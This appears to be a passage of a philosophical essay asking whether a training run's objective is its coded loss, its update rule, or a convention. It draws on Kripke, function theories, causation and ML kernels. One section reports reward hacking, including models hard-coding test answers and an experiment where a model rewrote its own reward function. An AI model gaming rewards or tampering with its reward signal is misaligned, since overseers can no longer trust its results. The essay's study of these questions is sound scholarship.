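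Several readers of Feser's post responded that we could look inside the machine and check its circuits. Kripke's answer is that real circuits overheat and jam, so a description of the circuits has to say which of their possible behaviours count as faults. As Burgess explains it, "malfunctioning" isn't a physical property of an object. An object malfunctions only *as an implementation of* some program, so the same event can be a fault relative to one program and correct relative to another. Saying that the machine would have answered 125 if nothing had gone wrong already assumes that the program was addition. We seldom notice the problem with computers because people designed them to run particular programs. A machine that "just fell from the sky" would have no intended program by which to judge its behaviour.

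The point applies to ordinary training code. A computer that stores weights in the usual 32-bit format can't represent numbers above about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If x is 10³⁸, then 4x is too large and the computer records infinity. One could say that program A fails to differentiate L there, or that it correctly differentiates another function that agrees with L for smaller weights. Engineers say it fails because L is the function they meant. If Kripke is right, the implementation argument therefore also depends on the designers' intentions, since it assumes that the machine computes L.

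*Kripke on functionalism and automata* (Stabler, 1987) argues that a small and natural addition to the standard account of what it means for a physical system to compute a function answers Kripke's criticism without circularity. Burgess mentions another possible reply, based on the work of the philosopher David Lewis. On this view, some distinctions exist in the world independently of human interests, and addition may be a more natural function than quus in this sense, in which case a machine that approximates both would be computing addition. Burgess finds this hard to believe.

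If one of these replies succeeds, it shows that the computer runs a program that subtracts 0.4x from x and 0.1y from y. But that program descends both L and L′. Neither is a contrived function like quus, and L′ is, if anything, the simpler of the two. The second premise could therefore hold even if Kripke's argument failed completely, because his argument concerns the step from a physical machine to its program, while the dispute about objectives mostly concerns the step from the program to a potential.

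### Specifications

Turner (2020), in *Computational Intention*, argues that a mathematical definition becomes a specification when somebody gives it authority over a program. For example, a mathematician can define the greatest common divisor of two numbers as the largest number that divides both, without referring to any program. Suppose somebody then uses this definition as the specification for a program. If the program returns 3 instead of 6 for the numbers 12 and 18, the programmer keeps the definition and repairs the program.

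If you instead found the same program on a scrap of paper, in an unfamiliar programming language, you might run it a few times and guess that it computes greatest common divisors. If it then returned 3 for 12 and 18, you would keep the program and reject the guess. The definition and the condition for the program to match it are the same in both cases, but the cases differ in which one you revise when they don't match. In the second case, Turner calls the definition a theory of the program.

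The designers' intentions explain the difference between L and L′ better than the implementation argument can. Suppose program A subtracts 0.3x from x when it should subtract 0.4x. Its author would look for the error in the program, whereas a theorist who had described A as descent on L′ would revise the description, perhaps by changing the metric. So L is a specification of A and L′ is a theory of it. For program B, these roles are reversed.

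Turner's distinction also helps with compiled programs. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the philosophy of computer science describes six levels of a computational system: intention, specification, algorithm, source code, machine code and physical execution. Each level sets the standard for the one below. If program A's machine code did not match its source code, people would blame the compiler. L is therefore still the standard for the compiled program, by way of the source code, even if the program never computes a value of L.

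Kripke's argument also raises a difficulty for this view. If no fact about a machine determines whether it adds, it isn't obvious that a fact about an engineer's mind determines whether the engineer meant addition. The older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* suggests looking at how people use a definition instead of at their mental states. People intend a definition as a specification when they use it to judge whether the program works. Engineers do this when they test a gradient by changing a weight slightly. At (1, 1), raising x by 0.001 raises L by about 0.004 and L′ by about 0.001. An engineer who accepts 4 as the correct derivative, and would have rejected 1, is using L as the specification. A sceptic could still invent a function that agrees with L on every test anyone will run, but L′ is not such a function, and the same doubt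 applies to the meaning of every formula.

Rapaport (2019), in *Syntax, Semantics, and Computer Programs*, argues against Turner that programs need not have purposes. That seems true of some programs, such as one somebody types at random to see what happens. But the design-history argument requires only that training programs have purposes, and people rarely spend money on a training run without a purpose.

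A more common complaint is that engineers want a useful model, not a low loss. Someone building a translation system would be unhappy with a tiny loss and bad translations. One possible reply, based on the six levels, is that the useful model belongs to the level of intention and the loss to the level of specification. The loss can then be the standard for the training run, while usefulness is the standard for choosing the loss. An engineer who dislikes the result and switches to another loss keeps the intention and revises the specification, as Turner's test would lead us to expect. But on this view the loss gets its authority from the engineer's intention. When a model has a low loss but isn't useful, the defender can still call the loss the objective of the run, but can't rely on it alone to judge whether training went well.

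### What the makers had in mind

So far the third premise rests on examples such as kettles. Philosophers have developed two families of theories that could support it, one based on intentions and the other on selection. (A third family, which identifies a component's function with its actual causal role in a system, gives more comfort to the view that only the update rule matters.)

The simplest intention-based theory holds that an artifact is for whatever some agent wants from it. The older Stanford Encyclopedia entry quotes Peter McLaughlin's summary, "No agent, no purpose, no function." As it stands, the theory is too permissive. An engineer could write a program that never changes the weights and sincerely intend it to lower L, but that would not make it a program for lowering L in any useful sense.

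Amie Thomasson's theory of artifact kinds adds a success condition, that something belongs to an artifact kind only if it results from a *largely successful* intention to make a thing of that kind. Program A meets this condition for L because its author intended it to lower L and it largely does. It also largely succeeds in lowering L′, but nobody intended that, so the intention requirement rules out L′, the rival potential. The success requirement rules out the program that does nothing.

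Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, in *Technical Functions* (2010), tie an artifact's function to a use plan, which is a series of actions, some involving the artifact, that a person can take to reach a goal. Roughly, an artifact has a function if its designers selected it for a capacity that helps the plan succeed, had good reason to think it had that capacity, and communicated the plan to users. A typical plan for a training program is to collect data, run the program until the loss stops falling, and keep the weights. The program contributes to this plan by lowering the loss.

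On this theory, the same program can have a different function in another plan. A technician might run program A all night to find out whether a new computer overheats. The loss would fall, but nobody would look at it, and the test would work just as well if it rose. Houkes and Vermaas can say that the program's function here is to keep the processor busy. Most people would probably add that A is still a program for lowering L, even though the technician is using it for something else. This relies on the plan A's author had when writing it, so the defender must give the original plan some priority over later ones.

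### What engineers keep

Selection-based theories of function don't require a designer's intention. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is Z if it is there because it does Z, and Z results from its being there. Hearts exist because they pump blood, so pumping blood is their function. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes a well-known counterexample by Christopher Boorse. A gas hose has a leak, and the leak persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. Wright's definition seems to imply that the leak's function is to poison people.

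Ruth Millikan's theory avoids this by requiring a history of copying. An item has a proper function if its ancestors had an effect that helps explain why they were copied. The leak has no ancestors. A defective heart is still for pumping blood because the hearts it descends from pumped blood. Training programs fit this pattern well, since engineers usually copy a program that lowered its loss, change parts of it, and keep the new version if it works. On Millikan's theory, a copy that fails to lower its loss can still have the function of lowering it, which is what the first premise of the argument requires.

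Butlin applies similar ideas to machine learning. Learning resembles natural selection because feedback preserves some features of a system and modifies others. When a feature persists because of an effect, producing that effect becomes its function. In AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, a pattern of activity that occurs with pictures of pandas comes to raise the probability of the label "panda". Training preserves the weights behind this effect because they produce it.

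These functions belong to parts of the trained network, and we can't use them to tell whether training has the objective L or L′. Programs A and B give the weights exactly the same feedback, so the same features persist for the same reasons. But Butlin also writes that "Forms of learning themselves have functions", and traces those functions to natural selection or to design by intelligent agents. A training program's function would then come from its engineers' design.

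Butlin accepts a similar verdict to the one about A and B: two systems with the same dispositions can differ in status because of their histories. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. One could train a second system to imitate the first by showing it the correct action for each situation. The two might behave identically, but Butlin regards only the first as an agent, because only its learning was sensitive to how its actions led to later rewards.

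Butlin reserves the word "goal" for systems that have learned in this way, so a supervised image classifier has functions but no goals. By the same test, a program that applies a fixed update rule to fixed data would have no goals either, because it never learns how to update. This is compatible with the design-history argument, which requires the coded loss to set the training program's function but doesn't require the program to pursue anything.

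The LessWrong post *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* considers how strongly engineers select for high reward in reinforcement learning. It replies to an earlier essay in which the user TurnTrout argued that reward is not what a trained agent aims at. The post agrees, but adds that researchers in the field are trying to build systems that maximise a reward function.

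According to the post, these researchers also want methods that need little computing power and data and that work on many tasks. A hand-written program that plays one Atari game perfectly would earn the maximum reward, but few researchers would find it interesting. The post also contrasts Dreamer, a method whose developers worked hard to obtain high rewards in many environments, with the work of Langosco and colleagues, who only needed a method good enough to produce policies they could study. So the score helps explain why both programs exist, but it explains much more about Dreamer.

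Feser reports an objection to selection-based accounts of the brain that carries over to training. The objection is that natural selection can't determine which program the brain runs, because for any program it might have given us, there is another with equal survival value. Programs A and B look like such a pair because they take the same steps, but engineers also select on the loss that the program prints. L and L′ rank the points (1, 0) and (0, 1.5) in opposite orders. If one run ended at each point, an engineer who reads L would keep the run that ended at (0, 1.5), and an engineer who reads L′ would keep the other. A history of such choices favours one function over the other, even though no single run does.

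This answer works only if engineers select on the coded loss, and often they select on something else. Suppose a classifier assigns one of two labels to each of two pictures. One version gives the correct labels probabilities of 0.99 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.6. The first version has the lower loss, with an average negative log probability of about 0.46 compared with 0.51, but it labels only one picture correctly, while the second labels both correctly. If engineers keep the more accurate version, accuracy explains better than the loss why its training set-up survived.

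A defender of the loss as the true objective can compare a training program to a heart, which supplies the body with oxygen by pumping blood. Natural selection favoured hearts because of both effects, but pumping is the heart's own contribution. Similarly, a training program tends to raise accuracy by lowering its loss, and lowering the loss is its immediate function. This argument is plausible when lower loss usually brings higher accuracy, but less so when engineers stop a run early because accuracy on new data has begun to fall while the training loss is still improving.

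A selection-based theory also covers programs that nobody worked out in detail. Researchers at Google found the optimizer Lion, published in 2023, by letting a search program mutate candidate optimizers and keep those that trained small networks well. Nobody had to understand its update rule before it passed these tests. A selection-based theory can rely on the tests, while a theory based only on intentions has to rely on the people who set up the search.

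### Defaults, late losses and accidental copies

The argument depends on somebody having chosen the loss for a reason, and the user of a program often did not. SGDClassifier, a tool in the Python library scikit-learn, uses the hinge loss unless the user asks for another. A student may train a spam filter with it and never learn which loss it uses. The library's developers chose the default without knowing anything about the student's emails.

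Houkes and Vermaas reasonably answer that users can inherit a function. People who boil water in a kettle rely on a plan that the manufacturer communicated to them, and they needn't know how the heating element works. The student likewise relies on the library's documentation. But the inherited purpose is now very general, something like "lower the hinge loss on whatever data the user supplies". A default can also outlast the reasons for it, because maintainers sometimes keep one to avoid breaking other people's programs, regardless of whether the loss suits the task. Such a default is more like Boorse's leak than like a heart, so the defender has to appeal to the intentions of whoever first chose it.

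AdaBoost is a harder case, because its update rule is older than the loss that textbooks now attribute to it. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced the algorithm in the mid-1990s. It builds a classifier by adding simple rules one at a time, giving each a vote, and increasing the importance of the examples the latest rule got wrong. Suppose the first rule gets two of ten equally important examples wrong. AdaBoost gives this rule a vote of ½ ln(0.8/0.2), or about 0.69. Before rescaling, it doubles the importance of the two misclassified examples and halves that of the other eight.

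In *Additive Logistic Regression* (2000), Jerome Friedman, Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani showed that these steps also minimise an exponential loss, one rule at a time. This loss is the average of e^(−yF), where y is +1 or −1 according to the correct answer and F is the total vote. In the example, a vote of size a gives

0.8e^(−a) + 0.2e^(a)

which is smallest at a = ½ ln 4, the vote that AdaBoost had already chosen. Freund and Schapire had reached the rule by another route, from a method for dividing bets among advisers, and wanted a combined classifier that made few mistakes.

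The design-history argument implies that lowering the exponential loss was not the objective of the original AdaBoost. In Turner's terms, the exponential loss was a theory of the program. The algorithm did lower this loss as reliably before 2000 as after, but program A also lowers L′ reliably, and a defender who has accepted the verdict on program A should accept this one too. The theory can later become a specification. Friedman and colleagues replaced the exponential loss with a logistic one and obtained a new algorithm, LogitBoost. The scikit-learn documentation now lists the exponential loss as an option for a general boosting program and notes that this choice recovers AdaBoost. People who write or run boosting in this form do hold the program to the exponential loss, so the same steps can have one objective in a program from 1996 and another in a program written today.

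Daniel Dennett would reject the priority this gives to makers. In *The Interpretation of Texts, People, and Other Artifacts* (1990), he argues that an inventor is just another user, who may know more than most about the invention but has no final authority over what it is for. In an earlier example of his, someone takes a vending machine made to accept American quarters to Panama, where a local coin sets off the same mechanism. Accepting that coin would be a mistake in the United States, but once people in Panama install the machine because it accepts the coin, that is what it is supposed to do, although nothing inside it has changed.

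By this reasoning, a team that adopts program A and judges its runs by L′ could change the program's objective without changing the code. The defender might amend the third premise so that the standard comes from the people who made *or adopted* the artifact. Then two teams could run the same program on the same day with different objectives. Dennett can accept this, because he doesn't think there is a deeper fact about function behind our best interpretations. Anyone looking for one true objective, however, has to decide whose purpose counts. In *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View*, Buechner (2018) raises the same question about Kripke's argument, where the issue is which user of a computer gets to stipulate its program, and leaves it open. A program's authors have some claim to priority, since their specification explains why the code has the form it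 does. That is a reason to consult them first, but it doesn't give them the final authority that Dennett denies them.

Finally, a faulty disk could fill with random data that happens to match program A character for character. Nobody would have written or selected this program, or copied it from anything. If it ran, it would reach the same weights as program A. The design-history argument implies that this program has no objective and can't run incorrectly, at least until someone finds it and puts it to use.

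Philosophers who explain functions by history have considered similar cases. Butlin discusses the "swampman", an exact replica of a living adult that forms by chance in a swamp, and accepts that it would not immediately be an agent. The older Stanford Encyclopedia entry similarly holds that an object that does arithmetic by accident is not by itself a calculator. A defender can likewise say that the accidental program merely behaves like one with the objective L.

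But the defender's two arguments now disagree. Under the implementation argument, the accidental copy has the objective L, because it contains a line that computes L and an engineer could retarget the program by replacing that line. Under the design-history argument, it has no objective, because nobody designed it. The compiled version of the original program has no identifiable loss, so only the design-history argument gives it the objective L. If the defender requires both conditions, neither program has an objective. If the defender accepts either one, both programs do, but "objective" then refers to two different properties. In either case, the accidental copy trains the same network as the original, step for step, without any designer having intended it.

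## The case that only the update rule is causally real

The accidental copy of program A suggests that the engineers' purposes never drove the training, and perhaps that the loss did not drive it either:

1. During training, the weights change only when the program applies an update to them.
2. Given the update, the loss makes no further difference to the new weights.
3. Whatever makes no further difference, given the update, does not drive training.
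4. So the loss does not drive training. It is only a means of deriving the update.

On this view, the loss helps explain why the update rule has the form it does, but training would proceed in the same way if the loss were removed and the update rule left unchanged.

Only the third premise is doubtful. The first two are hard to dispute, because anyone who knows program A's current weights and the amounts it subtracts can work out the new weights without knowing about L.

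### Intermediate causes and side effects

Philosophers of causation call the relation in the second premise screening off. The update screens off the loss from the new weights because, given the update, the loss provides no further information about them. But an intermediate cause screens off any earlier cause that acts only through it. Given the current in a light bulb, the position of the switch makes no further difference to whether the bulb lights up, but flipping the switch still causes the bulb to light. The third premise would also imply that the training data do not drive training, since given the update, it makes no further difference which examples led to it.

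A stronger argument would be that the loss isn't an earlier cause of the update at all. Low air pressure brings storms and also lowers a barometer's reading, but moving the needle doesn't cause a storm. If the loss is like the barometer reading, changing only the loss won't change the update. This is the kind of experiment that matters in Woodward's account of causation, and training code is simple enough to try it on.

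### What the backward pass uses

A language model first gives each word a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Suppose three words have logits of 1.946, 0.693 and 0. The exponentials are about 7, 2 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the second word is correct, the cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.609. One can also calculate it as the logarithm of the total, 2.303, minus the correct word's logit, 0.693.

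In the source code of PyTorch, a widely used library for training networks, the backward pass starts from a gradient of 1 when the loss is a single number and the user doesn't supply a starting gradient. This is correct because the chain rule starts with the derivative of the loss with respect to itself, which is 1 whether the loss is 0.001 or 1,000. A user who supplies a 2 instead gets gradients twice as large.

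The next step is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. The derivative of the logarithm of the total with respect to each logit is that word's probability, and subtracting the right word's logit contributes −1 for that word. The gradient is therefore the predicted probabilities minus the targets, which are 1 for the right word and 0 for the others. In the example it is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). This calculation does not use the loss value, 1.609. If a memory fault changed the stored loss to 1,000, the engineer would see the wrong number on the screen, but the weights would change exactly as before, so by Woodward's test the loss value here does not cause the weight change.

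Some engineers use this when they write fused kernels, which combine several graphics processor operations into one routine. *Liger Kernel* (Hsu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) describes a cross-entropy routine that calculates the gradient, predicted minus target probabilities, during the forward pass and writes it over the logits before the backward pass starts. The routine also computes the loss, but the gradient doesn't depend on it.

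*Cut Your Losses in Large-Vocabulary Language Models* (Wijmans, Huval and colleagues, 2024) introduces Cut Cross-Entropy, a method that comes slightly closer to using the loss. It reduced the memory needed to compute the loss of one two-billion-weight model from 24 GB to 1 MB by not storing the full table of logits. For each position in the text, the forward pass keeps the logarithm of the total, which is 2.303 in the example. The backward pass recomputes the logits in small blocks and uses the stored number to recover each probability, as in e^(1.946 − 2.303) = 0.7. It therefore uses one of the two terms in the loss but not their difference. A version that never subtracted 0.693 from 2.303 would train the same network, but its users couldn't monitor the loss.

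### An update without an objective

A program can also do without the loss function itself. Take this line of code, a version of which appears in the source code of the 1999 video game *Quake III*:

y *= 1.5 − x*y*y/2

The line multiplies y by the expression on the right. With x = 4 and a starting value of 0.4, running it repeatedly gives 0.472, then 0.498, and then numbers ever closer to 0.5, which is 1/√4. From a reasonable positive start, it converges to 1/√x for any positive x, yet it contains no objective.

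Someone can derive the line by looking for the y at which 1/y² − x is zero. Newton's method, which follows the tangent at the current point down to zero, adds (1/y² − x) × y³/2 to y, and this simplifies to the line above. It is then natural to call |x − 1/y²| the objective, and in the example this falls from 2.25 to about 0.49 and then 0.04. But the line also takes steps of plain gradient descent, with a step size of 1, on

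xy⁴/8 − y²/4

which has its lowest positive point at 1/√x too. The two functions disagree about other points. With x = 4, the first ranks 0.65 above 0.4 and the second ranks 0.4 above 0.65. Neither is in the program, so neither can be causing anything when it runs.

For this program, the view that only the update rule has causal effects is right. But somebody hard-coded the update, as with the transformer layer that could perform gradient descent on only one loss. The example shows that an update rule can work without a coded loss, but not what the loss does in programs that have one.

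### Programs that read the loss

In some programs the loss value does affect the update. Suppose the loss is the square root of the mean squared error, m, and m is 4, so the loss is 2. The derivative of √m is 1/(2√m), or 0.25 here. TensorFlow's *tf.raw_ops.SqrtGrad* calculates this derivative by dividing 0.5 by the loss stored during the forward pass. A fault that changed the stored loss from 2 to 4 would halve the gradient.

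The industry standard oneAPI has an equivalent routine, *SqrtBackprop*. By default it computes the gradient from the stored square root, but the user can set it to use the original input, 4, instead. The result is 0.25 either way. The loss value is therefore a cause of the update only under the default setting, although both settings train the same network. As with the compiler setting, it would be odd if this choice decided whether training had an objective.

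Line search creates a bigger problem for the argument. A program that uses it tries a step, checks whether the loss has fallen, and tries a shorter step if it hasn't. With a step size of 0.55, program A's first step from (1, 1) raises L but lowers L′, so A halves the step size and moves to (−0.1, 0.725), where L is about 0.28. Program B, with its learning rates adjusted to match, tries the same first step and accepts it because L′ has fallen. The two programs made identical updates without line search, but with it their first updates differ. The loss value therefore affects the updates, and so does the choice of which function to code.

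Other programs reduce the learning rate or end training when the loss stops improving. These rules often use the loss on held-out data, which the program never differentiates. People can also change the training in response to the loss. When the loss spiked during the training of PaLM, a 2022 language model, Google's engineers restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped a few hundred batches of data.

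An advocate of the update view can correctly reply that the complete update rule includes the comparison in a line search. But then the loss is part of the update rule, so the claim that only the rule is causally real no longer excludes the loss. The version of the argument that treats the loss as a barometer reading works best for a run with a standard loss and a schedule set in advance.

### Reward as an update signal

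In reinforcement learning, people usually describe the reward as the quantity to maximise. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) studies a very general version of this idea, that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a numerical signal. The paper aims to specify exactly what goals must be like for this to hold.

Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout and is not the Turner who wrote about specifications, has done the most to popularise a different view. He distinguishes the physically implemented loss, the computations that run on the machine during training, from the mathematical loss, the idealised function that theorists prove theorems about. He would keep both uses of the word but stop saying that a loss "represents" a goal, because he doesn't know what someone inspecting the code should expect to find if that were true. In these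 terms, Liger and Cut Cross-Entropy carry out different physical computations for the same mathematical loss, and only physical computations can change a weight.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on reinforcement learning, Turner (2022) proposes replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater". If a person rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, each press strengthens whatever computations led the robot to do so, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Turner concludes that trained agents will not primarily value reward. He regards reward as a schedule for reinforcing computations, not a measure of how good outcomes are, and adds that a similar lesson applies to loss signals.

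Reward and cross-entropy enter the update differently, though. In REINFORCE, one of the methods Turner's essay covers, the program multiplies each update by the reward that followed the action. If a system chooses among three actions with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, picks the second, and receives a reward of 3, its logits move in proportion to 3 × (−0.7, 0.8, −0.1). With a reward of 0, they would not move. So the reward value causes the update in a way that the cross-entropy value does not, and Turner's claim is about what sort of cause it is.

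His inference from this causal role is too quick. A number can both strengthen some computations and rank outcomes, just as exam marks both rank students and change how they study. His essay has a better argument. If a robot gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. The history of updates therefore doesn't single out reward as the target, which is much the same difficulty as with L and L′.

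Turner returned to the subject after language models began to "reward hack". He argues that the term covers both interfering with the reward signal for its own sake and finding unintended solutions that score well, such as hard-coding the answers to a test. He thinks nearly all the cases observed in models up to 2025 are of the second kind. In an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead a model into rewriting its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because a language model already has the concept of reward when reinforcement learning starts, so updates can strengthen thoughts about it. He still denies that reward functions represent goals in realistic settings.

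These findings are about what trained systems pursue. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a reply to the original essay, is also about this. It describes how REINFORCE might produce a network that acts as a Bayesian model of its environment and switches options after enough failures because that maximises its reward. REINFORCE itself contains no such model. If the reply is right, reward could be the target of the trained network even though the training program used it only to scale updates. Neither the findings nor the reply would settle whether the training process has an objective.

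*Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) distinguishes more carefully between reward as the signal for updating and reward as what the agent tries to obtain. Standard reinforcement learning uses one number for both. For example, in temporal-difference learning, a common method, a mouse might hear a sound and then receive cheese, with a reward of 1. If the mouse had expected no reward, its estimate of the sound's value rises by 1. The reward causes this change, and the estimate is a prediction of future reward.

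De Font-Reaulx argues that in animals and people, reward signals are evidence about a separate, hidden target, "basic value", much as signals from the retina are evidence about how far away something is. This evidence can be misleading. If an animal's hidden target is healthy eating but its signal responds to sugar, its estimates won't converge on the target.

This supports the update view by showing that a signal can drive learning without being what the learning is for. But it also suggests that the updates alone may not reveal the target. An animal that aims at sugar and one that aims at health would make the same temporal-difference updates if their signals both responded to sugar. They could still differ in other ways, since people can read how many calories a doughnut has and want it less. A simple training program has no such other way to show what it aims at, so anyone who claims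 it has a hidden target must appeal to the engineers.

### Functions as causal roles

The argument from design explained functions by their history. Robert Cummins's 1975 paper *Functional Analysis* offered an alternative that fits the update view better. For Cummins, a component's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. The heart's pumping helps explain how the body circulates blood. Its noise contributes nothing to circulation, but it has a function if we want to explain how doctors make diagnoses.

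When we explain how a plain training run changes the weights, the softmax, the gradient calculation and the optimizer all have functions, but the loss value of 1.609, like the noise, has none. It does have a function when we explain how engineers monitor the run. These functions don't depend on anyone's intentions, so the components of the accidental copy of program A have the same functions as those of the original.

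However, Cummins lets the analyst choose which capacity to analyse. We can analyse program A's capacity to lower L or its equally real capacity to lower L′, and its parts contribute to both. This supports the update view's claim that training has no single true objective, but it doesn't make changing the weights the only capacity worth analysing. Theories of this kind also have trouble with malfunction, because a faulty part that reverses the sign of a derivative simply contributes to a different capacity.

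### The loss value and the loss function

A defender of the coded loss can grant that the loss value, 1.609, changes nothing and still point out that the loss function shapes the gradient. Suppose an engineer replaces the cross-entropy with half the sum of squared differences between the predicted and target probabilities. The gradient with respect to the logits changes from (0.7, −0.8, 0.1) to about (0.252, −0.228, −0.024), though neither calculation uses the loss value. The third component has changed sign, so the new program raises the third word's logit instead of lowering it.

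In a program that differentiates its loss as it runs, as ordinary training programs do, changing one of the operations that make up the loss generally changes the update. The loss function is therefore an earlier cause of the update, even when the loss value is only a side effect. For such programs, this answers the argument that only the update rule is causally real.

The advocate's case is easier to make for a fused kernel, because the kernel's author has done much of the differentiation beforehand. To save memory, Liger processes a batch in chunks and averages the loss within each one. With chunks of 2,000 positions and a batch of 8,000, it multiplies each chunk's gradient by a quarter, since the intended loss is an average over the whole batch. The loss function explains the quarter, but mostly through what Hsu and colleagues worked out before anyone ran the kernel. An advocate can say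 that this is what "a means of deriving the update" meant.

Wijmans and colleagues note that because Liger calculates the loss and gradient together, a user who wants to change the loss, for example to ignore certain words, has to change the kernel. Cut Cross-Entropy keeps the two stages separate, so users can apply their own changes to the loss and the library will carry them into the gradient. The software therefore determines how much of the loss function is used during the run and how much only guided the programmer.

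### Explaining without being the immediate cause

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit argued in *Program Explanation* (1990) that a property can explain an event without directly producing it. A sealed flask of boiling water cracks because some molecule hits the glass hard enough. The water's temperature ensures that some molecule will do so, although the temperature itself doesn't hit the glass. We can learn from the temperature that the flask would have cracked even if that molecule had missed.

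A similar argument applies to the loss. An engineer who swaps the standard cross-entropy routine for Liger's, or uses less precise numbers, changes many of the updates slightly, but the cross-entropy usually still falls. We wouldn't expect this from a complete list of the updates in one run, but we would from knowing that every version descends the cross-entropy. An advocate of the update view could accept all of this, because Jackson and Pettit hold that the temperature does not itself produce the effect. But it would be odd to keep calling the loss mere bookkeeping when it supports predictions that the updates from one run do not.

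In *Mental Causation* (1992), Stephen Yablo went further and argued that the more general property can be the cause. He imagined a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and now pecks at a scarlet triangle. It pecks because the triangle is red, since it would have pecked at another shade of red too. A cause should be proportional to its effect, including what the effect needed and leaving out what made no difference.

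Under Yablo's proportionality principle, the coded loss can be a genuine cause of some effects but not others. Suppose program A runs for 200 steps and ends very close to (0, 0). The exact updates are too specific to be the cause, because smaller steps would have led to the same place. L is also too specific, because descending L′ would have led there as well. The result required only that the run descend some function with its only low point at (0, 0), in steps that were not too long. But if we ask why the line search rejected program A's first step, the right answer is L, not L′. The principle therefore gives no general reason to prefer the function in the code.

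### The update rule as an abstraction

The update rule is also less concrete than the argument assumes. The textbook gradient for the logits is the predicted probabilities minus the target probabilities, but a computer rounds its numbers. The bfloat16 format, which is common in training, can't represent anything between 1 and about 1.0078. If a program adds 0.003 to a weight of 1 three times, the weight rounds back to 1 each time, while summing the three increments first and then adding the total would give about 1.0078.

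Cut Cross-Entropy deliberately departs from the textbook rule by skipping any block of the gradient in which every probability is below 2⁻¹² (about 0.00024), because rounding would make most such contributions disappear. When Wijmans and colleagues fine-tuned existing models this way, the loss curves were indistinguishable from those of the standard method. In pretraining, which uses far more varied text, the models' predictions on held-out data got worse. Words that were rare or absent in the training data received no gradient, and adding numbers in low precision lost small contributions. The problem went away when the researchers stopped skipping blocks in the final layer's gradient and summed more carefully.

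Hsu and colleagues test Liger's kernels against ordinary PyTorch code and accept a relative error of up to 1% in bfloat16, sometimes more. By that standard, two kernels can implement the same update rule but produce different updates. One of their kernels also had the right formula but computed something else, because it read a derivative as if its entries were adjacent in memory when they weren't. This caused training to diverge in production.

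The same argument applies to the update rule. Given what the processor did, the official update rule makes no further difference to the weights. If that is enough to deny the loss a causal role, then the update rule is also just a tool someone used to design the processor's instructions. Those instructions are in turn an abstraction from voltages. Ned Block has asked whether this reasoning would make causal powers drain away entirely if physics had no lowest level.

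An advocate could accept that only the lowest level is causally real, but that view would apply to everything, not to losses in particular. The advocate could more naturally stop at the update rule because it predicts the next weights on many kinds of hardware. That is a good reason, but Jackson, Pettit and Yablo give the same kind of reason for higher-level explanations, and the coded loss can sometimes have the same advantage.

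Inferring an update rule from hardware still differs from inferring a loss from an update rule. If we set aside Kripke's doubts about whether a machine determines its program, someone who records the weights before and after enough steps can work out a simple program's update rule to within rounding, but can't tell from those records whether the loss was L or L′. The advocate can therefore replace the claim that only the update rule is causally real with a weaker one, that the weight changes support the update rule but don't support any one of the functions it descends over the others.

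## The case that the choice among equivalent objectives is a convention

If the weight changes don't support one function over its rivals, perhaps people should stop looking for the true one. A conventionalist holds that several functions describe a training run equally well, and that we choose among them based on what we want to know. In program A, L = ½(4x² + y²) measures the remaining error, so an engineer who cares about the network's performance will use L. The rival L′ = ½(x² + y²) is half the squared distance from the weights to (0, 0), where they settle, so someone who wants to know how far the weights still have to go will use L′.

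Mathematicians routinely make the second choice. A standard proof that gradient descent converges on a bowl-shaped loss works mostly with the squared distance to the lowest point, showing that it keeps shrinking. In continuous time that distance falls along every path, so by the theorem of Shoji and colleagues it is a rival potential wherever the weights are still moving. For the conventionalist, the engineer and the mathematician disagree no more than two travellers who measure a journey in miles and in hours, since those measures can rank towns differently without either ranking being the true one.

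A conventionalist can still reject some choices as mistakes. For example, a function that rises during the run is not a potential for that run.

### Geometry and universal forces

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach defended a view of this kind about geometry in *The Philosophy of Space and Time* (1928). In a simple version of his example, surveyors live on a surface and can't look at it from outside. They lay rods from a central point out to a circle and get a radius of 1.05, then lay rods around the circle and get a circumference of 5.44. On a flat surface, a circle with that radius would have a circumference of about 6.58.

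One explanation is that the surface is a dome of radius 1 and the circle lies 60° down from the top. Another is that the surface is flat, the circle's real radius is 0.87, and a force shrinks any rod laid along a radius. The shrinking increases with distance from the centre, and rods at the circle are half their normal length. Rods laid around the circle keep their length, so the surveyors still measure a circumference of 5.44, but they need more of the shrunken rods to cover the radius, so they measure it as 1.05.

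Heat also changes the length of rods, but the surveyors could detect this because steel and wood expand by different amounts. Reichenbach imagined a force that acts on every material alike and that no shield blocks, which he called a universal force. If universal forces are allowed, observations can test only the combination of geometry and force, so anyone can keep any geometry by adjusting the force to match. Reichenbach proposed stipulating that universal forces are zero. Given that stipulation, whether the surface is curved is a matter of fact, but the stipulation itself is neither true nor false.

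In training, the metric corresponds to the geometry and the potential to the force, and we can test only the two together against the updates. Reichenbach could choose a geometry and count on finding a force to match, but a theorist of training can't start from just any metric, because for some metrics no potential gives the observed updates. The theorist can instead choose any potential that decreases along every path, and there will then be a metric that gives those updates.

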